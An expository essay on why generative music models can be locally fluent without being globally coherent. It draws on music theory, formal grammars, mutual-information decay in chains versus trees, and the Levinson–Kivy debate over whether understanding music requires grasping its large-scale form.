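# Local Fluency and Global Coherence in Generative Models: What Music Shows About Measuring Understanding

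## Local fluency, global coherence and how music is organized

Local fluency and global coherence are properties of sequences that unfold in time, such as a story, a piece of music or a long series of actions. A sequence is locally fluent when each short stretch is well formed and follows plausibly from the one before. It is globally coherent when its distant parts fit together as a whole, as when a theme returns or the last chapter agrees with the first. The distinction matters for generative models, programs that learn from many examples how to produce new text, music or images, because their output can be locally fluent without being globally coherent.

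Suppose an evaluator listens to randomly chosen ten-second passages from a three-minute piece generated by a music model. Even if every passage sounds good, the evaluator does not know whether the piece has any organization, because music that wanders for three minutes would pass the same test. Listening to the whole piece helps less than one might expect, since listeners are only weakly sensitive to large-scale form. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) report in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* that evaluation has improved more slowly than generation, and that researchers have not settled on a common protocol, especially for full songs with lyrics.

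Fluency and coherence differ in timescale, the length of the stretch over which a relation holds, rather than in kind. *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) gives definitions from listening studies in which short-term structure means good repetition and reasonable development "within a close range", and long-term structure means repetition and connection across the whole song. Both definitions describe much the same relations over different ranges.

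Researchers disagree about how short a span of music counts as local, which can cause confusion. *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) treats a 30-second clip as a complete miniature. Its scoring guide awards up to two points each for local continuity, phrase relationships, development, pacing and ending, so a clip with perfect continuity and nothing else would earn 2 out of 10. *The Relative Importance of Local and Global Structures in Music Perception* (Tillmann and Bigand, 2004) treats anything under thirty seconds as a short window. Because the same clip is a whole in one work and a fragment in the other, a finding about "global" structure means little unless the reader knows how many seconds it covers.

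### Notes, keys and forms

A note is a sound with a definite pitch and duration. Western music draws its notes from twelve tones, and Tillmann and Bigand describe its pitch system as having three levels: tones, chords and keys. Three tones sounded together make a chord, and chords that often occur together make up a key. McDermott (2026) explains in *Music Cognition* that each key has a reference note, the tonic, on which melodies tend to end. The chord built on the tonic is the home chord. A chord's role depends on the key. For example, the C major chord is the home chord in C major but a less stable chord in G major.

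Most other chords create some pull back toward the home chord. The dominant, the chord built on the fifth note of the scale, pulls most strongly. Composers use it to make cadences, chord formulas that mark a provisional or final ending. Peterson, in the online textbook *Open Music Theory*, compares cadences to punctuation marks. A phrase is a relatively complete musical thought whose goal is a cadence. It sounds unfinished if it stops on the dominant and closed if it moves from the dominant to the home chord. Musicians measure a phrase's length in bars, which are short groups of beats.

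Small musical units group into larger ones. In the example Tan (2010) gives in *Psychology of Music*, the first line of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" is one phrase, in which "Twinkle twinkle little star" acts as a question and "how I wonder what you are" as the answer. The line in turn belongs to the whole tune. This nesting is one part of hierarchical structure, and the other is that some events govern others that are not next to them.

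The section is the level above the phrase, and musicians label sections with letters. In the Open University's *Introduction to music theory 1*, a repeated letter means that the music comes back, and a new letter means contrast. AABA is a section played twice, then something different, then the first section again. In older popular songs, each section typically lasts eight bars. Hughes and Lavengood, also in *Open Music Theory*, point to the Beatles' "I Want to Hold Your Hand", where the contrasting section (the bridge) enters at 0:52 and the opening music returns at 1:11. Some songs, such as "Blue Suede Shoes", have no contrasting section and repeat one unit throughout, a form that musicians call strophic and write as AAA.

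Sonata form works over longer distances and depends on keys as well as melodies. Its first part, the exposition, presents one theme in the home key and a second theme in a different key. A less stable development follows. The recapitulation then brings both themes back, both in the home key. Jarvis works through the first movement of Mozart's piano sonata K. 310, which is in A minor. The second theme first appears at bar 23, in C major. It returns in A minor about eighty bars later, and Mozart had to rewrite the passage before it so that the music would arrive in the right key.

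If Mozart had copied out the exposition again at that point, every bar would follow from the last exactly as it did the first time. The lead-in would be just as smooth, since the copy and the music Mozart actually wrote both start with the same theme in A minor. But the movement would end in C major, so it would lack tonal closure, which means ending in the key in which a piece began. Inspecting neighbouring bars would not reveal the fault.

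### How a generative model produces a piece

Most text models and many music models treat their material as a sequence of tokens, small units that the model predicts one at a time. In text, a token is often a piece of a word. *Music Transformer* (Huang, Vaswani and colleagues, 2018) describes a piano model with 388 possible tokens, each of which starts a note, stops a note, sets the loudness or moves time forward by a fraction of a second. At each step, the model uses the sequence so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in. A minute of piano music takes about 2,000 steps. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the likelihood of the whole piece.

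This procedure has no separate step for planning a form, and early results suggested that none would emerge. *Connectionist Music Composition Based on Melodic and Stylistic Constraints* (Mozer and Soukup, 1990) trained a small neural network on ten melodies by Bach. The network learned to predict about 95% of their pitches, but its own compositions were "lacking in global coherence". Mozer and Soukup thought it unrealistic to expect such a network to learn a pattern like AABA from a linear string of notes.

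Their network had to compress everything it had heard into a small fixed memory. A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, can refer back to any earlier token at every step. Using one, Huang and colleagues extended coherent piano music from about 15 seconds to about 60. In *The Ghost in the Keys*, Bradshaw, Spangher and colleagues (2025) gave a next-note piano model the opening of a newly written tune. The model repeated the melody several times, moved to a long interlude and then brought the melody back, which the researchers describe as an AABA structure. The evidence is thin because it is one example from a three-minute demonstration video, judged by the system's makers, but it does count against the idea that predicting one note at a time rules out this kind of structure.

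Diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean up a whole stretch of music over many steps, do not guarantee form either. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) applies this method to full songs and reports that repeated sections often appear without any instruction to include them, but this finding rests on the developers' own observations of representative samples, not a systematic listening test. In *Efficient Long-Sequence Diffusion Modeling for Symbolic Music Generation* (2026), some long outputs become less organized toward the end as small errors accumulate. *RPPNet* (2026) still describes long-term structure as a challenge and existing models as biased toward local statistical patterns. Knowing how a model works is therefore not enough to tell whether a given piece has form. Someone has to examine the piece with a method that can detect form.

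### Sixteen pieces with perfect joins

Two short passages, A and B, both begin and end on the home chord. A composer has four slots and may put either passage in each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible pieces. Each piece has three joins, with the home chord on both sides of every join. A checker that tests only the joins will therefore pass all sixteen pieces, even if the composer wanted AABA, which is only one of them.

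An obvious fix is to reward repetition, since musical form depends on passages coming back. Four slots make six pairs, so one can count the pairs in which both slots hold the same passage.

| Piece | Joins that pass (of 3) | Matching pairs (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| AABA | 3 | 3 |
| ABAA | 3 | 3 |
| ABAB | 3 | 2 |
| AAAA | 3 | 6 |

By this count, AAAA and BBBB tie for the highest score. AABA scores the same as seven other arrangements, so even an evaluator who knew the correct score in advance could not use it to pick out the correct piece.

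Checking longer spans helps. A checker that compares neighbouring pairs of whole passages, and allows AA, AB and BA but not BB, accepts eight four-passage pieces, including AAAA. If it instead checks three passages at a time and allows only the runs that AABA contains, which are AAB and ABA, it accepts only AABA. Because the same sort of check can fail over one range and succeed over another, it is useful to define coherence by timescale.

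In real songs, local cues carry some information about the form, more than they do in this example. Hughes and Lavengood note that bridges commonly end on the dominant, which makes a listener expect the return of A. A song that stopped after its bridge would therefore sound unfinished even to someone who had heard only the last few seconds. Finding out how much such cues reveal about the form requires experiments.

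A program can also check a form directly, by asking for contrast as well as repetition. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, built a benchmark in which language models write tunes to a specification. Some requests ask for sixteen bars in the form AABA, AABB or ABAB, with four bars to each letter. The program that checks the result computes

form score = repetition × contrast,

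where repetition is 1 if all units with the same letter match note for note, contrast is 1 if units with different letters differ, and each is 0 otherwise. A tune of four identical units scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Liu and Tang also trained models on a softer version of the score, which gives 0.7 for complete repetition and 0.3 for contrast, plus a bonus for satisfying the entire request. AAAA still earns 0.7, so only the contrast term and the bonus reward writing anything else. They seem to have been enough, since the share of tunes from a small model, Qwen3-4B, that met every requirement rose from 10% to 97% on 120 test requests that each included a form.

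That result shows that a model can learn a form that someone has defined exactly, but it shows less about musical form in general. The checker counts a single changed note as contrast, so a B section can pass without doing anything that a bridge does. The checker is also too strict about repetition, which it requires to be exact. It would reject Sarah Vaughan's 1957 recording of "Just One of Those Things", the Open University's example of AABA, because she varies the sections as they return and the band stretches out the last one.

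### Why use music

Music suits this question for two reasons. First, theorists have described its large-scale structure in unusual detail, in some cases as explicit rules for how small groups combine into larger ones, so an evaluator can say beforehand what a well-organized piece should contain. Second, music has no factual content to influence judgments of its structure. McDermott observes that it tends to convey emotion and mood rather than specific meanings. Readers of an essay, by contrast, react partly to whether its claims are true, and may forgive a poorly organized argument if they agree with its conclusion. McDermott also warns that research on music has concentrated on Western traditions, and most theories and experiments on musical form share this limit.

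Tillmann and Bigand suspected that the problem extends beyond music. They suggested that an eloquent speaker can hold an audience from moment to moment even when the talk as a whole has no structure, and that the audience may not notice. They had no data on language to test this idea.

The comparison is limited because a fault of organization in music is seldom an error. AAAA is the wrong response to a request for ABAB, but the same form is not a mistake in "Blue Suede Shoes." Text and action often come with a standard for what counts as an error. If a character dies in the second chapter of a novel and reappears alive in the ninth without explanation, the novel contradicts itself, however good both chapters are. If a software agent deletes a file in its third step and needs it in its fortieth, the task fails. An evaluator can identify such faults without a theory of form, provided the inspection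 covers both the earlier event and the later one that conflicts with it.

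## What formal theory says about short-range and long-range structure

Evaluating music requires a theory of form, unlike evaluating a plot or a software task. The most detailed theories treat a piece as a tree in which a few events form the main structure and the rest elaborate them. Researchers can then calculate how strongly distant events depend on each other and compare the result with a process that only moves from one event to the next.

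### Schenker's levels

Heinrich Schenker (1868–1935), an Austrian theorist, held that all tonal works elaborate roughly the same skeleton, in which the bass moves from the home chord to the dominant and back. Musicians write this as I–V–I, numbering chords by their position in the scale. Schenker called the skeleton the background and the notes of the score the foreground, with a middleground between them. Tillmann and Bigand describe the levels as a path from the simple skeleton to the full surface of the piece.

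One chord of the background can span hundreds of bars, even though it does not sound continuously. Theorists say that the music prolongs this chord when the other chords in the span decorate it or lead back to it. In C major, a G chord between two C chords may be a one-beat decoration or the V of the entire piece. The three chords can be identical in both cases, so an analyst who looks only at neighbouring chords cannot tell which role the G chord has.

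### Reducing a phrase step by step

Schenker left much to the analyst's judgment. Fred Lerdahl, a composer, and Ray Jackendoff, a linguist, tried to state the rules explicitly in *A Generative Theory of Tonal Music* (1983). *Music and Language 25 Years After Lerdahl & Jackendoff's GTTM* (2009) calls the book a landmark in the history of music cognition. Their theory has four components. Grouping divides the music into motifs, phrases and sections. Metre is the pattern of strong and weak beats. Time-span reduction picks out the most important event in each stretch of music, and prolongational reduction traces how tension builds and relaxes.

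A four-bar phrase in C major might have two chords in each bar: C G, C F, C Dm, G C, where Dm is D minor. The bars group into two pairs, and the pairs make up the phrase. The first chord of each bar falls on the stronger beat.

The next step in time-span reduction is to choose a head, or dominating event, for each bar. Tillmann and Bigand name two criteria, position in the metre and stability in the key. In each of bars 1 to 3, the C chord is the head because it has the stronger beat and is more stable. In bar 4 the criteria conflict, because G has the stronger beat but C is more stable. A special rule for cadences keeps these two chords together as a unit headed by C.

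The next step repeats the procedure over pairs of bars. The opening C represents bars 1 and 2, and the cadence represents bars 3 and 4 because it closes the phrase.

| Level | Bar 1 | Bar 2 | Bar 3 | Bar 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase as written | C G | C F | C Dm | G C |
| One head per bar | C | C | C | G C |
| One head per pair of bars | C | | | G C |

The remaining chords are C–G–C, or I–V–I. The opening C and the G of the cadence are now adjacent, although five chords separate them in the phrase. The first step removed the G in bar 1, even though it too stands between two C chords.

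Prolongational reduction groups some of the same chords differently. The time-span tree places Dm in bar 3, subordinate to the C before it. The prolongational tree attaches Dm to the G after the bar line, because in terms of tension it leads into that chord. The linguists Katz and Pesetsky (2011), in *The Identity Thesis for Language and Music*, compare the prolongational tree to the syntax of a sentence and the time-span tree to its prosody, the way a speaker phrases it aloud. They also argue that the theory does not adequately explain why a cadence, which needed a special provision in the example, establishes a key and brings a passage to a close.

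Despite the word "generative" in its title, Lerdahl and Jackendoff's theory analyzes music rather than producing it. Katz and Pesetsky distinguish a parser, which assigns analyses to a given piece, from a grammar, which separates possible pieces in a style from impossible ones. The theory is a parser, so an analyst can draw some tree even for a piece that wanders. Anyone using the theory to test coherence therefore has to look at what the tree contains, for instance whether its top level has an opening and a cadence in the same key.

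### Rewrite rules for harmony

The theorist Martin Rohrmeier has written a grammar of harmony that works in the opposite direction, from the whole piece down to the chords. It consists of rewrite rules, each of which replaces one symbol with one or more others. A simplified version needs only a few:

- tonic region → tonic region, tonic region
- tonic region → dominant region, home chord
- dominant region → subdominant region, dominant chord
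- any region → a single chord of its own type

Subdominant chords are those that commonly prepare the dominant, such as F and Dm in C major. The last two bars of the example phrase come out as follows:

1. tonic region
2. tonic region, tonic region
3. C, tonic region
4. C, dominant region, C
5. C, subdominant region, G, C
6. C, Dm, G, C

The rules introduce the final C at line 4, before they determine which chords lead up to it. If another rule let the subdominant region split in two, as the tonic region does, the phrase could become C, F, Dm, G, C. Further splits could make the phrase arbitrarily long, but it would still have to end with G and then C.

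Rohrmeier's full grammar also lets a region hold a passage in a new key while the larger tree stays in the old one. Tonal closure follows from this. In the Mozart sonata movement, the top of the tree is a region in A minor, and the C major theme sits inside it. A version that copied the exposition and stopped in C major could not be derived from that starting point, even if its transitions were smooth. However, the grammar covers only harmony, not themes. The first and last rules alone produce C, C, C, C, and nothing in the grammar requires a melody to return.

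### Chains and trees

Grammars of this type are context-free, meaning that a rule can rewrite a symbol regardless of the symbols next to it. The simplest alternative is a Markov chain, in which each event depends only on the previous event or on a fixed number of previous events.

A chain has trouble with keys because its predictions depend only on the most recent chords. Suppose two pieces contain the same long passage in C major, but the first has C major as its home key and the second began in A minor and must return there. A chain that uses the last ten chords gives the same probabilities for what follows the passage in both pieces. If it stays in C major 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time for the first piece and at most 30% of the time for the second. A designer could label every chord with the home key, which would take 24 labels to cover the major and minor keys. But the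 passage in C major may itself contain a passage in F major, and each further layer of nesting multiplies the number of labels by up to 24.

The difference also shows up in how fast dependence fades. Suppose each event is tense or relaxed with equal probability, and each link between two events copies the value with probability 0.9 and switches it with probability 0.1. The correlation across one link is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Across two links, the values agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the correlation is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, or 0.8^2. Across n links, it is 0.8^n.

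In a chain, two events 64 steps apart have 64 links between them, so their correlation is 0.8^64, about 6 in 10 million. Guessing that the later event matches the earlier one would be right 50.00003% of the time.

Suppose the events are instead the 128 leaves of a binary tree, with the same copying along every branch. The first leaves of the left and right halves are also 64 steps apart, but the path between them has only 14 links, seven up to the top of the tree and seven down. Their correlation is therefore 0.8^14, or about 0.04. That is weak, but roughly 70,000 times as strong as in the chain, and the same guess would be right 52.2% of the time.

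The table makes the comparison at other distances, always measuring from the first leaf of the tree.

| Steps apart | Links in the chain | Correlation in the chain | Links in the tree | Correlation in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.17 | 8 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.0000006 | 14 | 0.04 |

Doubling the distance squares the correlation in the chain, but in the tree it adds only two links, which multiplies the correlation by 0.64. The correlation falls exponentially in the chain and as a power law in the tree, where it is proportional to the distance raised to a fixed negative power.

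The tree is the weaker of the two at short range. Leaves 64 and 65 are adjacent, with one ending the left half and the other starting the right, but the path between them is 14 links long and their correlation is only 0.04. A tree alone therefore does not make the joins between large sections smooth, and real music also needs local connections.

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, proved general versions of these results. They measured dependence by mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one symbol X saves in specifying another symbol Y:

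I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero when the symbols are independent. When dependence is weak, mutual information is proportional to the square of the correlation, so it falls faster but keeps the same type of curve.

Lin and Tegmark's proof for Markov chains uses the table of probabilities for moving from each symbol to the next. Applying the table repeatedly shrinks the starting symbol's influence at a rate that depends on the table's second-largest eigenvalue, which is 0.8 in the example above. Some unusual chains, such as those that cycle forever, keep a constant dependence, but no Markov chain gives a power law. In a tree where every symbol has q children, two symbols at distance d typically have about 2 log_q(d) links between them, so a dependence that declines exponentially with the number of links declines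 as a power law in d. Lin and Tegmark showed that some context-free grammars behave this way, though others do not because they are simple enough for a Markov chain to imitate.

### Power laws in real sequences

Lin and Tegmark then measured mutual information in real data: a human chromosome, English and French text, and Bach's Partita No. 2. In each case it fell roughly as a power law with distance. The musical evidence is slight, because it comes from 5,727 notes of a single work, without their rhythm, loudness or octave. The text results also call for caution, because Lin and Tegmark noted that poems seemed to account for much of the long-range dependence in the French sample, and web-page markup for much of it in the Wikipedia sample. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reports an exponential decline over the first ten characters of cleaned-up text,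 followed by a slow tail that a reader could mistake for a power law.

*Predictability and Statistical Memory in Classical Sonatas and Quartets* (Chen-Plotkin, Kulkarni and Bassett, 2025) uses a larger musical sample, the top line of 605 files of music by Mozart, Haydn, Beethoven and Schubert, but compares only notes one to ten places apart. Over that range, the statistical dependence between notes declines with distance, and an exponential curve fits this decline well. Ten notes seldom reach beyond a phrase, so the result has little bearing on how sections relate.

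In the same data, a chain with one note of memory scored better than a chain with two for 35 of 45 Mozart sonata movements, after a penalty for extra parameters. The penalty is heavy because the longer memory raises the number of parameters from 132 to 1,584, and many of the pieces have fewer than 2,000 notes. A one-note chain can score better on this test and still be unable to produce long-range structure like that of Mozart's sonata K. 310, where a theme returns in a different key after about eighty bars.

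Even a clear power law would be weak evidence of a tree. In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) checked Lin and Tegmark's assumptions against the grammatical trees of about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Dependence between word types did follow a power law, but not for the reason Lin and Tegmark proposed. They assumed that dependence falls exponentially with distance in the tree, but it followed a power law there too. The trees also lean heavily to one side, so words far apart in the tree were much closer together in the sentence than the argument requires. English Wikipedia and a Japanese collection gave similar results. Nakaishi and colleagues leave open whether the larger trees of paragraphs and chapters fit the argument better. Sections of music are more like paragraphs and chapters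 than like sentences, but they would need the same check.

The inference also fails for a simpler reason. *L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas et al., 2025) describes a sequence in which every token is the same as the last. The mutual information between any two tokens is then as high as possible, however far apart they are, yet remembering one token is enough to produce the whole sequence. This is the AAAA problem again, since pure repetition scores as strong long-range structure on a measure that compares two points at a time.

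Chen and colleagues prefer to measure how much information the first half of a passage gives about the second half. For the repeating sequence, that amount is the same at any passage length. In books and Wikipedia articles, it kept growing with length across thousands of tokens.

### What a transformer can represent and learn

These results rule out short-range statistics as a source of unlimited nesting, but not next-token prediction, which can use a very long context. Lin and Tegmark considered a chain that remembers the last 1,000 symbols and dismissed it as impractical because, even with only four possible symbols, its table of probabilities would need about 10^602 entries. A transformer with a fixed context window is technically a chain of this type, but it computes the probabilities from the context instead of looking them up in a table. The theorem about exponential decline constrains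 it only at distances well beyond its window.

Memory is still a constraint. Chen and colleagues proved that the size of a model's stored state limits how much information it can carry from the first half of a passage to the second. That state grows with the passage in a standard transformer but stays the same size in recurrent networks, such as Mozer and Soukup's, and in Mamba, a more recent design. On 4,096-token passages from old books, a small transformer and a Mamba model of similar size predicted early tokens about equally well, but the transformer predicted later ones better. Chen and colleagues stress that enough storage is necessary for handling long contexts but not sufficient.

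Transformers can represent simple trees. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) explicitly constructs a transformer that solves next-word prediction for context-free grammars of fixed depth. This shows that suitable parameter values exist, but not that training will produce them.

Experiments on artificial languages suggest that training finds tree structure, starting from the bottom. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, studied next-token training on text generated by a tree grammar. Correlations between tokens can reveal the tree's hidden symbols, and longer-range correlations reveal higher ones. But long-range correlations are weak, and random noise hides them in a small training set. The usable range grows with the amount of data, so a model trained on more examples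 can recover more levels. *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) reports a similar order within a single training run, where a transformer trained to fill in masked symbols learned short-range levels before long-range ones.

If music models learn in the same order, global coherence should come later and need far more data than local fluency. That would explain why the gap between them is so common without implying that it is permanent. However, applying results on artificial grammars to music is a large step. Nakaishi and colleagues warn that a model's ability to learn such grammars does not account for its ability to learn the syntax of real languages, and the same caution applies to musical form.

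Lin and Tegmark also proposed using mutual information to evaluate generative models. They trained a recurrent network on Wikipedia, had it generate text, and measured the mutual information between symbols at different distances in both texts. The generated text matched Wikipedia at short distances but had much less mutual information at long ones. This comparison requires no theory of grammar and can reveal a deficit that an average prediction score hides. A match would prove less, because sequences with very different organization can have the same mutual information at every distance.

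### Whether anyone hears the tree

All of this concerns the structure of pieces, so a critic can accept that composers build trees and still deny that listeners hear them. *Analysis and cognition of musical structure* (2010), a textbook chapter, points out that a theory of how music is organized is not always a theory of how people experience it. Lerdahl himself distinguished the rules a composer uses from the rules a listener unconsciously applies, and gave Pierre Boulez's *Le Marteau sans maître* as a case where the two differ greatly.

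The theorist Dmitri Tymoczko makes the same objection to Lerdahl and Jackendoff. In *Review-Essay on Fred Lerdahl's Composition and Cognition*, he writes that they simply postulate that listeners hear music as a rich hierarchy, and that this does not match his own experience. One theorist's introspection cannot settle the matter, but Lerdahl and Jackendoff also relied on the intuitions of experienced listeners.

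Their theory is hard to test partly because it aims to describe "only the final state" of a listener's understanding, not the mental processes that lead to it (quoted in Katz and Pesetsky). Evidence that people fail to track a tree while the music plays would therefore not directly refute the theory. In *Hearing structure in music*, a thesis that Rohrmeier co-supervised, Cecchetti (2024) takes the more testable position that listeners build the analysis as they go and revise it when later events do not fit. Cecchetti's experimental results were compatible with this position, and the thesis presents them as evidence that such processes exist, not as a complete account of listening. Experiments with reordered music can test whether the trees people build extend over minutes.

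How much the objection matters depends on the evaluator's task. The score shows whether a movement ends in its home key, and a model that regularly fails to return to that key has a limitation even if no listener minds. But a claim that the output is worse to listen to needs evidence from listeners.

Experts also disagree about the structure of individual pieces. McFee, Nieto and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Hierarchical Structure in Music Annotations*, compared pairs of expert analyses for 884 recordings. Each analysis divides the recording into large sections and then into shorter phrases. Some disagreements are superficial, as when one expert marks phrases where another marks sections and the two analyses are compatible. Others reflect different readings of the piece, for instance when one expert attended to the harmony and another to the instruments. McFee and colleagues therefore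 reject the usual practice of scoring a program against a single analysis treated as correct. An evaluator who measures a generated piece against a single tree may likewise count as a fault something on which two experts would differ.

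## Whether understanding music requires a grasp of the whole piece

Even when experts agree about the form of a piece, a listener may not need to grasp that form to understand the music. Architectonicism holds that grasping large-scale form is part of understanding a piece, whereas concatenationism holds that following the music from moment to moment is enough for basic understanding. If concatenationism is right, a test of global coherence measures something other than understanding.

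### Gurney and Levinson

The idea goes back to *The Power of Sound* (1880) by the English writer Edmund Gurney. In a passage quoted by London (1999), Gurney argues that listeners attend to each part of a long movement as it comes, and never take in the whole movement as they would a great building, through views that "sweep over and embrace the whole". He concludes that their pleasure in the whole is only the sum of their pleasures in the parts.

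The book attracted little attention. More than a century later, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson developed its thesis in *Music in the Moment* (1997), in four propositions:

- Understanding music is centrally a matter of grasping individual bits and the immediate progression from one to the next.
- Enjoyment comes only from the successive parts, and not from the whole or from relations between distant parts.
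- Musical form is centrally a matter of how convincingly each moment follows the last.
- The value of music rests wholly on its parts and on the successions between them.

Taken strictly, the fourth proposition implies that a music model with a memory of half a minute could write music as valuable as any.

Levinson's main claim concerns basic musical understanding, where "basic" means fundamental to any further understanding, not elementary. This understanding consists mostly of abilities, such as following a passage with absorption, humming it back, sensing how it might continue and grasping the emotion it expresses. Renero (2009), in *Experience and Consciousness*, illustrates this with Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Listeners should recognize the opening motif as Beethoven transforms it and feel its drama, but they need not know that the first movement is in sonata form or that the motif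 returns quietly beneath the second theme.

Strictly speaking, a listener hears only one note or chord of a melody at any instant. Levinson uses "quasi-hearing" for the experience of seeming to hear a longer span, in which the notes just past and about to come are vividly present without effort. Lalitte and Bigand (2006), in *Music in the Moment?*, report that psychologists put the longest such span at 5 to 10 seconds, while Levinson allows up to 30. The difference matters for short forms. The bridge of "I Want to Hold Your Hand" lasts 19 seconds, so when the opening music returns, the end of the previous A section still falls within a 30-second span but not a 10-second one.

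London identifies two main arguments in the book. The first is that knowing a piece's form has little effect on how the music sounds as it plays. London gives the example of a piece built entirely on golden-section proportions. A listener who has to be told about the proportions evidently could not hear them, and the music sounds the same after the listener is told. The second is that awareness of form is only awareness of an arrangement, abstracted from the musical events themselves. Both arguments rest on the premise that whatever matters in music as an art must be audible, so the limits of hearing and memory also limit what can matter.

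Someone could label every section of a movement from a diagram and still be unable to follow the tune. That person seems to understand the music less well than a listener who can hum the tune but has never heard of sonata form. This comparison also supports Levinson's view that moment-to-moment listening is more fundamental than knowledge of form, but a listener without that knowledge may still lack something important.

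### What Levinson concedes

Levinson never denied that large-scale form exists or that noticing it can help. Renero quotes a list of five ways awareness of form might contribute: making a passage more impressive, making a transition more convincing, assisting quasi-hearing, helping listeners perceive more complex aesthetic qualities, or giving an intellectual pleasure of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Music*, Levinson allows that some exceptional pieces cannot be understood without awareness of form. But he considers its usual contribution small, and compares it to icing on a cake.

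Levinson rejects the view that understanding music requires conscious awareness of its form. His view allows music heard several minutes ago to affect how a listener hears the present moment, provided that the listener does not have to think about it.

The psychologist Bruno Repp questioned how much of the original idea this leaves in *'Music in the Moment'* (Levinson, Cox and colleagues, 1999), a published symposium on the book. Tozawa's *Music is a Chain or a Hierarchy of Events?* recounts his suggestion that the processes behind moment-to-moment experience may themselves be hierarchical and mostly subconscious, and that listeners gradually learn a piece's large-scale form over many hearings. A listener who seems to follow only the present moment might then be relying on knowledge of the whole piece without realizing it.

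### Kivy's reply

The philosopher Peter Kivy defended architectonicism in a 2001 essay. He agreed that any understanding of music requires following it from moment to moment, but denied that this is enough to understand most Western classical music. According to Tozawa, Kivy compares basic understanding to the bottom layer of a seven-layer cake.

One of Kivy's examples is the last movement of Mahler's Ninth Symphony, which is tonal and so in a familiar system. A listener may still fail to make sense of it because they lack the big picture and do not know where anything belongs or why. Levinson replied that being able to follow a musical system in general does not guarantee understanding a particular piece in it. The baffled listener may simply not yet hear how each moment of the Mahler leads to the next. Both explanations fit the case. If a diagram of the movement cleared up the confusion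 at once, that would favour Kivy's explanation. If only repeated listening did, either could still be right, because repeated listening also teaches the form.

Kivy also appealed to his own experience. Between the ages of 12 and 17, he came to listen more for large-scale form and enjoyed classical music far more. But he also began to hear more local detail, so it is unclear which change increased his enjoyment. Levinson attributed the disagreement partly to differences in habit and temperament.

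Kivy also challenges the division between hearing and thinking. Levinson treats the grasp of form as intellectual and therefore marginal to musical experience. Kivy answers that sophisticated concepts can be part of how listeners hear music, much as a birdwatcher's knowledge is part of seeing a distant shape as a hawk.

London finds support for a similar point in Levinson's own earlier work. Levinson imagined that Richard Strauss had written the exact notes of Schoenberg's *Pierrot Lunaire* in 1897, fifteen years before Schoenberg did, and argued that Strauss's piece would be more bizarre and more upsetting. Listeners need to know musical history to hear it that way. If knowing when a piece was written can change how it sounds, knowing its layout presumably can too.

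Levinson and Kivy disagree less than they appear to. In a line that Goehr (2002) quotes, Kivy says classical music requires "knowing stuff", at least for its full effect. Levinson is mainly describing the minimum needed to understand a piece, while Kivy is describing what it takes to understand one well.

### When a theme comes back

Returning themes are a serious difficulty for concatenationism. The philosopher Stephen Davies, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Perspectives in the Philosophy of Music*, points out that people can recognize a theme several minutes after it first appears without knowing anything about the form. This recognition is perceptual, but it reaches back much further than quasi-hearing does. Davies concludes that awareness of form has to arise from listening, which is a weaker claim than that such awareness is irrelevant. Recognizing a motif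 across a symphony, as in the Beethoven example, also takes a long memory.

According to Levinson, a listener hears a returning phrase first as familiar and then as somehow fitting, without consciously comparing it with the beginning. London objects that finding a return fitting requires some awareness of its role in ending the music. London adds that anyone with a basic understanding of a piece would surely recognize whether it was ending.

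Mozart's K. 310 can be used to separate familiarity from fit. The faulty version that copies the exposition is more familiar than the one Mozart wrote, because its second theme returns in the same key as before. If only familiarity mattered, the copy should satisfy listeners at least as well as the original. If listeners find Mozart's version more fitting because it returns to the home key, they must have retained some trace of that key for minutes. Experiments that change the final key of a piece can help to decide between the two accounts. If listeners cannot tell the difference, that supports Levinson's account.

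### If listeners do not notice

When Levinson restated the theory in 2015, he cited research in which even accomplished musicians missed large structural changes as long as each moment led smoothly to the next. Tillmann and Bigand likewise describe perception as sophisticated over short stretches but only approximate over long ones. In a review of *Musical Concerns*, Gracyk accuses Levinson of using experiments selectively, because the book also claims without good evidence that ethically admirable songs improve their listeners' characters. The charge is fair, but it does not weaken the experiments on musical structure.

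The experiments could mean that large-scale form does not matter, or that most listeners understand less than they could. A reader who overlooks a contradiction in a novel has missed something, however absorbing the book was. Music seldom contains contradictions, so we need another standard for judging whether a listener has missed something.

Levinson holds that the value of a piece is the value of the experience it offers to suitably prepared listeners. By this standard, a casual listener's failure to hear some feature of the form proves little, since Levinson thinks that preparation usually requires knowing the style and hearing the piece several times. But if no prepared listener could hear the feature, it would have no bearing on the music's value.

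Architectonicists cannot reply that everyone misunderstands, because then no result could count against them. They need to find listeners who do hear the form and explain what hearing it allows those listeners to do. Such listeners might be able to say how close a movement is to its end, predict the key in which a theme will return, or notice that a performance has skipped a section. The most informative subjects are therefore people who know a piece well or have learned what to listen for. If first-time listeners miss a change, they may have failed to understand the piece, or understanding it may not require hearing the form.

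Renero tries to end the dispute by distinguishing kinds of understanding. Levinson's listener has know-how, the practical ability to follow music, while Kivy's also has propositional knowledge about its structure. The two can coexist, and each comes in degrees. Levinson replied to Renero privately that both sides already recognize different kinds of understanding, and disagree about how important each is and how far one depends on the other. This is a good reply, because naming two abilities differently does not show that either can exist without the other.

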